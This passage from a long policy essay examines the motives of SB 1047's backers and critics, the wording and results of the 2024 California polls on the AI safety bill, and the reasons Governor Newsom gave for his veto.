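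His other arrangements do not suggest that he was after money. He took a salary of $1 a year as safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and later $12 a year from the data company Scale AI, with no equity in either. The two portrayals of him also conflict somewhat, since a person who really expects to be dead within 20 years is unlikely to pursue a long-term scheme to corner the market in compliance software. Fear and money could still both have influenced him, but evidence that one did is not evidence that the other did.

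### Ball's case that effective altruists had captured Wiener

Ball wondered why Wiener, who he believed wanted to represent San Francisco in Congress, would alienate the industry that mattered most there. He found an explanation in housing policy. Since at least 2018, Wiener had championed the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which wants cities to allow more homes. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of the movement and had given it around $5 million. Of this, $500,000 had gone to the group California YIMBY by the time it sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, SB 10, which Newsom signed in 2021. Ball concluded that effective altruists had influenced Wiener for years and that it was no surprise he shared their views on AI.

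This connection is weak. The money went to a housing group rather than to Wiener, and a senator from San Francisco would know about the city's housing shortage without a foundation's involvement. Newsom also helped the housing cause by signing SB 10, and he later vetoed SB 1047.

Supporters have supplied better evidence of influence than Ball did. The story of a blogger's former girlfriend explaining AI risk to a state senator, and Wiener's visits to "A.I. salons", suggest that people worried about catastrophe reached him early and persuaded him. But legislators form most of their views on technical subjects by listening to people who know more than they do. It would be a problem if he had refused to listen to anyone else. Ng complained of something close to this, telling Goldman that Wiener "didn't say much during our call" and that the amendments had not answered his concerns. But Wiener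 accepted many other changes from critics.

Ball offered a second explanation that does not depend on the first. He thought Wiener and his colleagues saw themselves as the country's technology regulators because Congress would not act, and he quoted Wiener saying roughly the same about net neutrality. The same legislature was considering bills on algorithmic bias and deepfakes, so its interest in regulating AI extended well beyond the concerns of the Center for AI Safety.

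Ball was much warmer about the movement after the veto. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he called it "pro-science, techno-optimist" and "a long-term friend" of people who want technology to transform the world for the better. Winning may have made it easier to be gracious, but Ball, one of the bill's sharpest critics, evidently did not regard its backers as a cult.

### The other two sponsors

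Teenagers founded Encode Justice to give young people a say over AI. Astral Codex Ten quotes a description of it as a movement of a thousand young people on every inhabited continent, and reports that some people called its leader, Sneha Revanur, "the Greta Thunberg of AI". In the long passage that the Senate committee quoted from Encode Justice's letter, the group discussed testing, protection against hackers and monitoring after release, and did not mention extinction. It also told the committee that the bill would not burden smaller start-ups, or businesses and academics that only used AI.

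Economic Security Project Action had different concerns. Astral Codex Ten calls it "a generic progressive nonprofit" and jokes that it "isn't part of our conspiracy". It wrote to the committee about market power, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models while also owning businesses that competed with their customers. The March draft accordingly required large developers and cloud companies to publish their prices and forbade them to discriminate unlawfully between customers. The group also came up with CalCompute, the public computing cluster. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the group's California director, Teri Olle, as saying after the vote that it was time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "unchecked power".

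Astral Codex Ten speculated that a deal had combined this group's wish list with that of the AI safety people, as often happens in coalitions. A critic could fairly say that the safety half of the bill still came mainly from the Center for AI Safety, and that CalCompute was included to win a respectable ally. But if so, the supposed sect had sought outside help before the bill's first hearing and given up some of the text in return. The allies also shared a distrust of large companies. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, warned the committee that if private donations paid for CalCompute, the money would probably come from the companies the bill was meant to regulate.

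### The wider coalition

The main supporters who joined later had a mixture of reasons, and several had little interest in the end of the world.

| Supporter | Main reason for support | Shared the worry about extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Serious risks need binding law | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Long-standing concern about AI safety | Yes |
| AI company employees | Varied, including protection for whistleblowers | Some did |
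| Anthropic | Amended bill probably worth its costs | Its chief executive did |
| SAG-AFTRA | Copying of actors' voices, loss of work | Some members did |
| Economic Security Project Action | Power of large technology companies | Not its focus |

Hinton's statement for Wiener's press release shows how someone with a high p(doom) might defend the bill in ordinary terms. He said nobody 40 years earlier, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would come. He was still passionate about its potential in science and medicine, but thought the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". He did not mention extinction, but he had given his own p(doom) in public and was hardly hiding it, though critics like Jeffries might call the omission another disguise.

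Musk's support helped the backers because opponents were presenting the bill as the work of Democrats who distrusted progress, a charge that was difficult to make against him. His support was not independent of the Center for AI Safety, however. Hendrycks, the center's director, was advising Musk's company xAI, and Astral Codex Ten guessed that he deserved much of the credit for Musk's support. xAI was also likely to build models covered by the bill, so Musk was backing a law that would apply to his own company as well as its rivals.

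Anthropic, which Astral Codex Ten counts as a supporter, took a guarded position. After the legislature adopted many of the amendments the company had proposed, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but it was not sure, and it never campaigned for the bill as the sponsors did.

SAG-AFTRA is the clearest example of a supporter with different motives. Astral Codex Ten got the impression from the union's letter to Newsom that it was angry about AI copying its members' voices and taking their work, and would have backed almost any bill against AI. Ball made the same point as a criticism, writing that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred of the union's members, some of whom dismissed the possibility of catastrophe and "supported SB 1047 anyway". His criticism is also quite good evidence against the claim that the bill's supporters all shared the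 same beliefs about AI. However, a later open letter from people in show business did express concern about existential risk.

SEIU California, which represents service workers, and the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times also backed the bill. Nathan Robinson, the socialist editor of *Current Affairs*, said he used to regard most claims about AI's disruptive potential as hype and some as science fiction. He changed his mind after using the products, and listed autonomous weapons, engineered viruses, cyberattacks and deepfake pornography among his worries. Some on the left had accused people who feared extinction of exaggerating AI's power to help the companies sell it.

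These supporters' independence is debatable. Encode Justice recruited the actors, Hendrycks may have recruited Musk, and a sponsor compiled the list of 100 endorsers. But political campaigns normally spread through personal contacts, and the opponents' campaign did too. The sponsors also found people who disagreed with their central belief but still wanted the bill, which would have been harder for a sect.

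### The opposition beyond venture capital

Ball claimed that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism had opposed SB 1047 for months. Support from the unions and the newspaper shows that he overstated this, but his list of opponents was impressive. Hundreds of academic researchers thought the bill unworkable. Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, whose standing matched that of Hinton and Bengio, opposed it, as did Ion Stoica of Berkeley. So did Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democratic members of the House, who were not opposed to regulation in general.

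Lovely accused a16z of lying about the bill but named Ball and Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, as critics who had argued in good faith. There was clearly a case against SB 1047 that was independent of a16z.

The business associations argued against the bill in ordinary lobbying language. On 23 August, shortly before the Assembly vote, the California Chamber of Commerce told members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that its coalition supported safe innovation but that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill. It wanted a national approach and noted that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments. Two days earlier, OpenAI had written to Wiener that federal policy would be better than "a patchwork of state laws". Wiener told the Los Angeles Times he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own, but that getting one through Congress would be "an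 uphill fight".

One popular argument against SB 1047 was that it would entrench the biggest developers. Chamber of Progress told the Senate committee in April that the bill would do this by treating models built on existing ones more favourably than new rivals. Other critics suspected that the big companies wanted the bill for this reason. Google, Meta and OpenAI then all opposed it, which made it much harder to maintain that they had been quietly promoting it. Chamber of Progress might still have been right about the bill's effects, since a law can protect large companies that dislike it.

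### When a motive is a reason for doubt

Each side tried to discredit the other by questioning its motives. Goldman reported that Hendrycks had told Bloomberg venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". If he was right, their opposition was poor evidence that the bill was bad.

Suppose a reader thinks a bill is as likely to be bad as good, and then learns that an investor opposes it. If, to use invented numbers, the investor would oppose 95 per cent of bad AI bills and 90 per cent of good ones, the chance that the bill is bad rises only from 50 per cent to about 51. If the investor would oppose 90 per cent of bad bills but only 30 per cent of good ones, it rises to 75. The investor's financial interest matters because it makes the first pattern more likely.

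Hendrycks's beliefs weaken his own endorsement in much the same way. Suppose that a law would remove one per cent of the danger from AI, whatever the danger is. For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 80 per cent, the law cuts it by 0.8 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, it cuts it by 0.001 points, which is 800 times less. The first person will accept costs to start-ups and open-source developers that the second would find absurd. So a legislator who doubted the 80 per cent had good reason to discount Hendrycks's opinion that the bill was worth its costs. (Economic Security Project Action, which would probably welcome most limits on Big Tech, deserves a similar discount.)

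This version of the critics' argument is sound, but narrower than the one they usually made. It applies to judgements about whether the bill was worth having, but not to claims about its contents, whether from supporters or from a16z, because anybody could check those against the text. If Hendrycks said the bill exempted a $5 million model, his p(doom) was irrelevant to whether he was right.

Open Philanthropy's grants add little reason to doubt the center's motives. The foundation wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and funded people who already shared that goal. Like most charities, the center had an interest in keeping its funders happy, and grants can make a small school of thought look bigger than it is. But the foundation was already withdrawing, and its grants did not depend on whether SB 1047 passed. Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan were a more serious conflict of interest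 because they might have become more valuable if the bill passed.

The opposition raises plenty of concerns by the same test. a16z had stakes in OpenAI and many AI start-ups, and according to Lovely, one of Newsom's closest advisers worked for it as a lobbyist. A legislator who could not check the details should therefore have given little weight to the firm's overall verdict, though these ties don't make its complaint about the definition of "reasonable assurance" any less accurate.

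A firm's past accuracy is a better guide to its reliability than its interests are. In November 2023, a16z wrote to President Biden that researchers had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, whose inner workings nobody understands well. A senior researcher at Google DeepMind said this was "massively against the scientific consensus", and Martin Casado later retracted the claim. That claim and the errors in the firm's August letter were good reasons to verify its statements about SB 1047 before repeating them.

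Li's position resembles Hendrycks's in some ways. Her article in *Fortune* did not disclose that a16z had invested in her start-up, which was worth about $1 billion. The investment doesn't refute her argument about the shutdown clause, and she may have held the same opinion without it. The omission mattered because readers took her for an independent academic. Pelosi's statement described her as "viewed as California's top AI academic", without mentioning the investment. Hendrycks gave up his shares within days of the Pirate Wires report. But he had been helping to write a law, which calls for a higher standard than writing an opinion article.

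Some of the supporters' suspicions were weaker than anything in the Pirate Wires report. Astral Codex Ten raised the possibility that Pelosi's investments in AI had influenced her, or that she wanted to damage Wiener because he might run against her daughter for her seat in Congress. The writer admitted that these ideas were conspiratorial and offered no evidence that either motive had influenced her. Pelosi represented San Francisco and knew many people in technology, which is enough to explain her decision.

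The endorsement that best meets this test came from employees of the companies the bill would have regulated. Lovely reports that more than a hundred AI researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supported it. Three of those companies, counting Google as DeepMind's owner, were lobbying against it, so many of the researchers were publicly contradicting their employers and stood to gain little by it. They were a small share of the companies' staff, and some, like Kokotajlo, shared the fear of extinction. But they knew the technology first-hand, and it is hard to describe them as outsiders to the industry.

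## What polls found about public support

After the veto, Lovely wrote in The Guardian that prominent opponents of SB 1047 had claimed "literally no one wants this". Supporters of the bill outnumbered opponents in eight of nine polls from 2024, usually by a wide margin, and opponents led in the other. But most of these polls came from organisations with a stake in the outcome, and the results depended heavily on how pollsters described the bill.

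### The sponsors' polls

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned the earliest known poll. David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely California voters by phone and online between 18 and 22 May. In its *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), 77 per cent of respondents supported the proposal and 55 per cent of respondents supported it strongly. Among Republicans, 73 per cent supported it.

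Respondents were judging a favourable description of the bill. Under this description, companies developing the most powerful AI systems would have to test them for safety before release. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or the Attorney General could hold it accountable. The description included no objections to the bill and did not mention any cost. After the veto, *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, turned this result into a claim that 77 per cent of Californians had supported SB 1047. The poll had found that 77 per cent of likely voters approved of the favourable summary, three months before the legislature settled the bill's text.

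Economic Security Project Action, another sponsor, put nearly the same description to a national sample. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports that, of 1,136 registered voters polled between 11 and 13 September, 78 per cent supported the bill, 12 per cent opposed it and 10 per cent were unsure. The similarity to the earlier 77 per cent means less than it seems to, because both groups were responding to nearly the same wording.

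The 80 per cent figure that Economic Security Project Action publicised came from a second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill and did not allow "not sure" as an answer. Support was two points higher than on the first question and opposition was eight points higher, so the people who had been unsure seem to have opposed the bill by about four to one. Fortune (2024) repeated a figure of nearly 80 per cent in its report on the veto.

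### The AI Policy Institute's polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank founded by Daniel Colson, ran three California polls before the bill passed. AIPI wants government to regulate AI and reduce the risk of extinction, and it openly says it aims to "shape public opinion" and pressure lawmakers. Its questions were still fairer than the sponsors' because they included arguments from both sides.

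The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,000 California voters online on 9 July and found that 59 per cent supported the bill and 20 per cent opposed it (*New Poll*). The Future of Life Institute, which also backed the bill, released the results two weeks later in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). Both organisations highlighted respondents who worked in technology, of whom 64 per cent supported the bill and 17 per cent opposed it. Neither published the size of that group. If it made up a tenth of the sample, the 64 per cent figure would have a margin of error of at least nine points, though sampling error would probably not account for a 47-point lead.

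In the second poll, of 1,000 voters on 4 and 5 August, 65 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll*. AIPI also asked about the changes that Anthropic wanted. Only 17 per cent agreed that companies should be liable solely after a catastrophe, while 69 per cent wanted the law to enforce safety standards beforehand. Some 56 per cent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, and 16 per cent wanted to remove it. The Appropriations Committee removed it ten days later, so the bill ended up milder on these points than most respondents preferred.

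A third poll in late August put support at 70 per cent, according to Lovely's report in The American Prospect. He later wrote that support had risen over time, which fits the three results of 59, 65 and 70 per cent. Opposition also rose between the first two polls, so net support (the percentage for minus the percentage against) barely changed, from 39 points in July to 40 in early August. Fewer people said they were unsure in the second poll, and those who had made up their minds split fairly evenly.

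### The poll that the Chamber of Commerce promoted

Bold Decision, a polling firm, interviewed 1,005 likely California voters online between 9 and 12 August. It found 28 per cent in favour of the bill, 46 per cent against and 26 per cent neutral. Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm, called this "a clear 18-percentage-point gap" in a memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The memo names no client, but the California Chamber of Commerce probably paid for the poll. The chamber publicised it just before the final votes and defended its wording, and Bold Decision also worked on the chamber's annual poll that November (CalChamber, *The People's Voice*, 2024).

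The result appeared in Politico's California newsletter before the question was available. The chamber later added the full results to its website without announcing it. Lovely obtained the wording and asked people on both sides about it.

Respondents read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and would make small start-ups pay potentially tens of millions of dollars if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that "some say" such rules would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. The question did not include an argument for the bill, an explanation of what it was meant to prevent, or the word "safety".

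The preceding question had already emphasized AI's economic benefits. It cited an estimate that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. California had about 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so the upper estimate implied an increase of more than half. Four in five respondents said leadership was important, and they then immediately read that a proposed law might drive the industry away.

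Wiener called Bold Decision's question a "manipulative push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Strictly speaking, a push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey, run by people with no interest in the answers, whereas Bold Decision collected and reported answers from a proper sample. Its question was loaded, meaning that the wording pushed respondents towards one answer. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely that the question was "really badly biased" and expressed surprise that it had produced only 46 per cent opposition. Teri Olle of Economic Security California also pointed out that opposition fell short of a majority, and called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst".

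Denise Davis replied for the chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill, and highlighted the penalties that developers might face. Her defence partly holds up, because the bill did contain financial penalties and the new agency was still in the text when Bold Decision was interviewing people. But the only companies the question mentioned were small start-ups, which would not have had the duties that led to those fines.

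Olle's criticism also applies, though less strongly, to the YouGov poll her own organisation commissioned about two weeks later. That poll described the bill much more accurately but gave respondents no reason to oppose it.

### A question that both sides helped to write

Dean Ball, who had accused the backers of living in an echo chamber, worked with Colson on a poll of 1,018 likely California voters, conducted online on 13 and 14 September. Critics had objected to the AI Policy Institute's earlier questions, and the two men agreed on new ones. According to the institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62 per cent of respondents supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it, with 53 per cent of Republicans in favour.

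| What respondents read | Bold Decision, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | "Small startup companies" | "Developers of large AI models" |
| Their duties | To carry out bureaucrats' orders | Safety protocols, audits and certified compliance |
| New state body | An agency deciding how models can be developed | A board to regulate large models |
| Enforcement | Possible fines of tens of millions of dollars | Civil actions by the Attorney General |
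| Case against the bill | Companies may leave, taking jobs and investment | Power may concentrate in a few companies, and open-source AI may suffer |
| Case for the bill | None | AI may help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so developers should take precautions |
| Support and opposition | 28 to 46 | 62 to 25 |

Net support was minus 18 in the first poll and plus 37 in the second, a gap of 55 points. Chance explains little of the gap, because each poll had about a thousand respondents, and two samples of that size from the same public would rarely differ in net support by more than about eight points.

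Nothing happened in the four days between the end of AIPI's second poll, which found net support of plus 40, and the start of Bold Decision's that could have turned a 40-point lead into an 18-point deficit. Opinion might still have moved during the month between the polls, since the legislature amended the bill and Elon Musk endorsed it.

The remaining possible explanations are the wording, the question that came before it, and smaller differences such as the answer choices (Bold Decision let people say they were neutral) and how each firm recruits. A pollster could separate these by putting each question to a random half of one sample, but nobody is known to have done so. Wording and context together probably account for at least 40 of the 55 points, since some voters had just read about bureaucrats fining small companies, an idea most people would dislike.

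In the joint poll, support also varied among the same respondents depending on the question. Net support was 37 points on the first question. It fell to 26 points (54% to 28%) when people chose between longer versions of each side's arguments, and to 15 points (48% to 33%) when they saw the arguments along with the names of prominent supporters and opponents. Adding the names changed Democrats' answers most, from 61% to 24% in favor to 50% to 32%, while Republicans' answers hardly changed. This may be because Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, headed the list of opponents.

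A long advertising campaign by opponents could have made a bill with such soft support unpopular. But more respondents supported the bill than opposed it on every version of the question that Ball helped write.

The joint question had two flaws. It left out the $100 million threshold, though mentioning it would have helped the supporters, and it put the supporters' arguments last, when they were freshest in respondents' minds. The order does not seem to have mattered much, because AIPI's July question put the opponents' arguments last and still found net support of 39 points.

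Both polls also asked whether the federal government or California should set AI policy. Bold Decision found that respondents preferred the federal level by 51 per cent to 25. In the joint poll, 47 per cent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 per cent thought only the federal government should act. The apparent conflict here may not be real, because someone can prefer a national law and still want a state law while Congress does nothing.

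### Polls from outside the campaign

Lovely conceded in his Guardian article that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted the surveys he cited, and that opponents dismissed them as biased. He did not mention a poll by three California universities that was tied to neither side. USC's *State poll* (2024) reports that 56.9 per cent of 1,685 likely voters supported SB 1047 and 14.7 per cent opposed it. The interviews took place between 12 and 25 September, as part of a survey mostly about elections, and the universities published the results the day after the veto.

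USC's announcement summarises the bill as requiring developers of advanced models to adopt safety measures, but does not give the question's wording. If respondents read only that summary, the wording favoured the bill. However, the researchers had no apparent stake in the result, and one of them, Christian Grose, also mentioned the fear that the bill would drive away jobs and innovation.

BSP Research interviewed 902 Latino voters by phone and online for the Latino Community Foundation (2024). Two charitable foundations funded the poll. According to Economic Security Project Action, 75 per cent of those interviewed supported SB 1047. The bill's sponsors counted the Latino Community Foundation among its backers, so this poll is less independent than the university polls.

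| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Respondents | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for a sponsor | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters | 77% | Not published |
| AI Policy Institute | 9 July | 1,000 voters | 59% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision, promoted by the chamber | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI's third poll | Late August | California voters | 70% | Not reported |
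| Latino Community Foundation | Released in September | 902 Latino voters | 75% | Not reported |
| YouGov, for a sponsor | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters, national | 78% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, with Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | 62% | 25% |
| USC and two other universities | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely voters | 57% | 15% |

The four polls that published opposition figures and either gave both sides' arguments or came from the universities found net support of 37 to 42 points. That is probably the best estimate of how Californians felt after hearing a short description of the bill. YouGov's one-sided description produced net support of plus 66 nationally, about 25 points higher than in those four polls. Bold Decision's produced minus 18, which was 55 to 60 points lower. Clients on both sides used wording that favoured their position, but the wording that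 hurt the bill moved the result about twice as far.

### How voters reacted to the charge of fearmongering

AIPI's July question partly tested the portrayal of the backers as doomers. Respondents read that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering" and of creating needless red tape, according to the full wording in Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). After reading this, 59 per cent supported the bill. The survey later repeated the accusation and asked respondents which side's arguments they agreed with more. They favoured the supporters' arguments by 57 per cent to 16, with 27 per cent unsure. Among Republicans the margin was narrower, at 42 to 28. When AIPI included the charge again in August, respondents favoured the supporters' arguments by 70 to 16.

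This only partly tested the "doomer cult" portrayal. The question combined the accusation of fearmongering with warnings about innovation, small developers and open-source AI, so respondents could not accept or reject it separately. Fearmongering is also a milder accusation than belonging to a cult, and it implies exaggerating a danger rather than sincerely believing in it. No published question from these polls used the words "cult" or "doomer".

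An opponent could fairly complain that the accusation of fearmongering, which AIPI had worded, made his side look bad, since people who don't follow a dispute may dislike whichever side starts with insults. The joint poll dropped the accusation and gave Ball's side a case about concentrated power, present-day harms and the need for a national policy. That case attracted 28 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the set of arguments that included the accusation. The samples and the supporters' arguments also differed, so the 12-point gap can't be attributed to dropping the accusation alone, but it suggests that opponents had more to gain from their policy objections than from the accusation.

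Bold Decision's question contained the most hostile description of SB 1047 that any pollster tested. It criticized the bill only over fines, bureaucrats and lost jobs, and didn't mention the backers' beliefs about doomsday. Whoever wrote it apparently thought voters would care more about the economy.

### How much the answers can bear

Few voters are likely to have known much about SB 1047 before a pollster described it. In Bold Decision's poll, 87 per cent had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but none of the published results shows how many had heard of the bill. The July poll suggests that opinions about the bill were shallow. Support was 59 per cent immediately after the arguments, but fell to 47 per cent, with 38 per cent unsure, when the same people were asked whether their own representatives should vote for it. Asked about Newsom, 52 per cent wanted him to sign the bill,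 14 per cent wanted a veto and 34 per cent were unsure.

Most people supported the bill, but many said it would not affect how they voted. In July, 47 per cent said a legislator's support for it would make no difference to their vote, while 38 per cent said it would make them more likely to vote for that legislator and 16 per cent said less likely.

Most of the polls used online panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys. Pollsters adjust the results to match the electorate on characteristics such as age, education and past votes, but volunteers may still differ in unmeasured ways, such as how comfortable they are with technology. The published margins of error do not account for these differences, as YouGov notes of its own. The differences probably did not create the majority for SB 1047, because the two polls that also used telephones, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying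 arm and the Latino Community Foundation, recorded some of the highest support.

People could also support safety tests without believing that AI would cause extinction. The poll questions that mentioned dangers referred to cyberattacks, biological weapons, the power grid and the financial system. A respondent could say yes to all of them and still find Hendrycks's 80 per cent absurd. Gary Segura, the lead researcher on the Latino Community Foundation's poll, described its respondents as "not alarmist" about AI, although they "overwhelmingly" favoured reasonable regulation. Governing reports that about 56 per cent of them called AI "just a new tool", while the other 44 per cent thought it a bad idea that would eliminate jobs. Since 75 per cent supported SB 1047, many of its supporters must have seen AI as just a new tool.

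The polls are strong evidence against the claim that only a sect wanted such a law, but they don't show that the public shared the backers' fears.

### Surveys after the veto

Later surveys on AI rules found similar majorities, and some had similar faults. In May 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, a national poll of 1,022 voters found 70 per cent against the ban, including 68 per cent of Republicans. But *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from Common Sense Media, which was campaigning against the ban, shows that the statement these voters endorsed also gave a reason to oppose it, that it could weaken protections for children online.

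*Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence because it covered AI broadly and was not part of a campaign for one bill. Researchers at Carnegie California, a think tank programme, surveyed 1,601 adults in the state through YouGov in June and July 2025. Majorities thought safety should take priority over innovation, and respondents wanted the government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm, which were the core duties of SB 1047. Democrats were keener than Republicans to put safety first. Respondents were hardly hostile to the industry, since 66 per cent thought AI important to California's economic growth and competitiveness.

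By July 2026 Massachusetts was considering rules that included safety frameworks for major developers and a commission to look at outside audits. The MassINC Polling Group found that 75 per cent of the state's voters supported them, the broadcaster GBH reported, but support for nine specific regulatory steps averaged only 56 per cent. Anthropic, which favours such laws, sponsored the poll. In California two years earlier, by contrast, most of the individual provisions in AIPI's July poll were more popular than the bill itself. Required safety measures had 74 per cent support, and an emergency shutdown capability, which critics had called a kill switch, had 73 per cent.

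## Why Governor Newsom said he vetoed the bill

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) told the State Senate that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. His other main objections were that it took no account of where people used a system and was not based on evidence about how AI was developing. The words "extinction", "existential", "doomer", "cult" and "science fiction" do not appear in the message. Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned" and did not criticize its sponsors.

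### The message, argument by argument

Newsom's first objection was to the bill's threshold of $100 million and 10^26 operations. He wrote that regulating only the biggest models could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". A voter who hears that California has dealt with dangerous AI might stop worrying about a $20 million model trained on genetic data, which the bill would not have covered. But the usual remedy for a law that covers too little is to widen it or pass a second one. False confidence justifies a veto only if it would do more harm than the bill's precautions would do good, and Newsom did not argue that it would.

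His second, stronger objection was that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Developers can already shrink a capable model by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one's answers. TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, quotes Ashwinee Panda, who found the veto message "remarkably prescient" for this reason. But a distilled model needs a large model to learn from, and SB 1047 would have required the large model's developer to test it. Newsom also complained in the same sentence that the bill might curtail innovation. The two complaints are in tension, since covering small models as well would put more innovators under the law.

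The third objection was that the bill ignored whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Two reporters whom TheZvi quotes said that a small model may help run an electrical grid or handle medical records, while a large one answers customers' questions. Newsom was right that the bill made no such distinction. His claim that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems was weaker. The bill set standards for developing and releasing a model, and the developer would have had no extra duty if a shop used the model to answer questions about refunds. The law firm Covington & Burling noted that Newsom's approach resembled Colorado's SB 205, a law based on the risk of particular uses.

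Finally, Newsom objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He seems to have meant a study of what AI systems can do and how quickly that is changing. As examples of the approach he preferred, he cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks, his own agencies' study of threats to infrastructure, and more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. His objection has some merit, because nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^26 operations. But such a study needs test results from the largest models, which the companies own. SB 1047 would have required those companies to run the tests and keep the records.

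Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He rejected the view that "there's no problem here to solve", and he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. The current risks he listed included threats to critical infrastructure, one of the harms SB 1047 named.

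A reader could take Newsom's phrases "real threats" and "actual threats" as an echo of the doomer portrayal, since they suggest that other people were worrying about unreal threats. He did not say which threats those were.

### What he had said earlier that month

On 17 September, Newsom discussed the bill on stage with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) quotes him as wanting regulation that "supports risk taking, but not recklessness". He worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He also said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. "I can't solve for everything," he said. "What can we solve for?"

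Newsom was also thinking about the state's economy. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He described some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature as "more surgical".

Newsom came closest to the language of the bill's harsher critics when he contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones. The House Democrats who opposed the bill had drawn the same contrast in their letter of 15 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their complaint that the bill largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks like misinformation". Newsom may have picked up the distinction from them, though it is common in arguments about regulation. It concerns how much evidence there is for a danger, which people can disagree about without calling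 each other fanatics.

At the same conference, Newsom spoke of a responsibility to address "more extreme concerns that I think many of us have". The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that he said even AI's "biggest and strongest promoters" had these concerns. Andreessen had attributed much the same concerns to a cult and to people with something to gain.

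Observers took Newsom's remarks about a chilling effect as a sign that he would veto the bill. According to TheZvi, the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 per cent to 20 per cent that day. Yet the veto message, issued 12 days later, does not mention open source. TheZvi found the change hard to believe, because Newsom had first worried about the bill's effect on small developers and then complained that it did not apply to them.

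TheZvi also looked for signs of a chilling effect in share prices. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, hardly moved on 17 September or when trading resumed after the veto. This suggests that investors did not expect SB 1047 to shrink the industry as a whole. It is poor evidence about open-source projects and start-ups, whose prospects have little effect on Nvidia's shares.

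### How his reasons compare with the campaign's

Two coalitions asked Newsom to veto the bill. In the 27 August letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the signers said the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated the development of models. They also acknowledged that its supporters had adopted several amendments "in good faith", wording at odds with the idea that those supporters had a hidden agenda. The California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) followed on 6 September. The chamber and its allies agreed that efforts to promote AI safety were "critical", but objected to what they called unrealistic guarantees, untenable liability, intrusive identity checks on customers and kill switches.

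The table compares Newsom's message with these letters and with the claims that a16z, Y Combinator and their allies had made since June.

| Newsom's message | The campaign's claim | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The bill covers only the largest models | It would soon cover many more, including start-ups' models | Opposite |
| Small models may be as dangerous as large ones | Small developers need protection from the bill | Opposite |
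| The bill ignores where a system is used | The state should regulate misuse instead of models | Shared |
| Rules should follow evidence | The risks are theoretical | Partly shared |
| The bill may curtail innovation | It would hinder innovation and investment | Shared |
| California may need to act alone | AI safety is a matter for the federal government | Opposite |
| No mention | Developers could go to jail | Absent |
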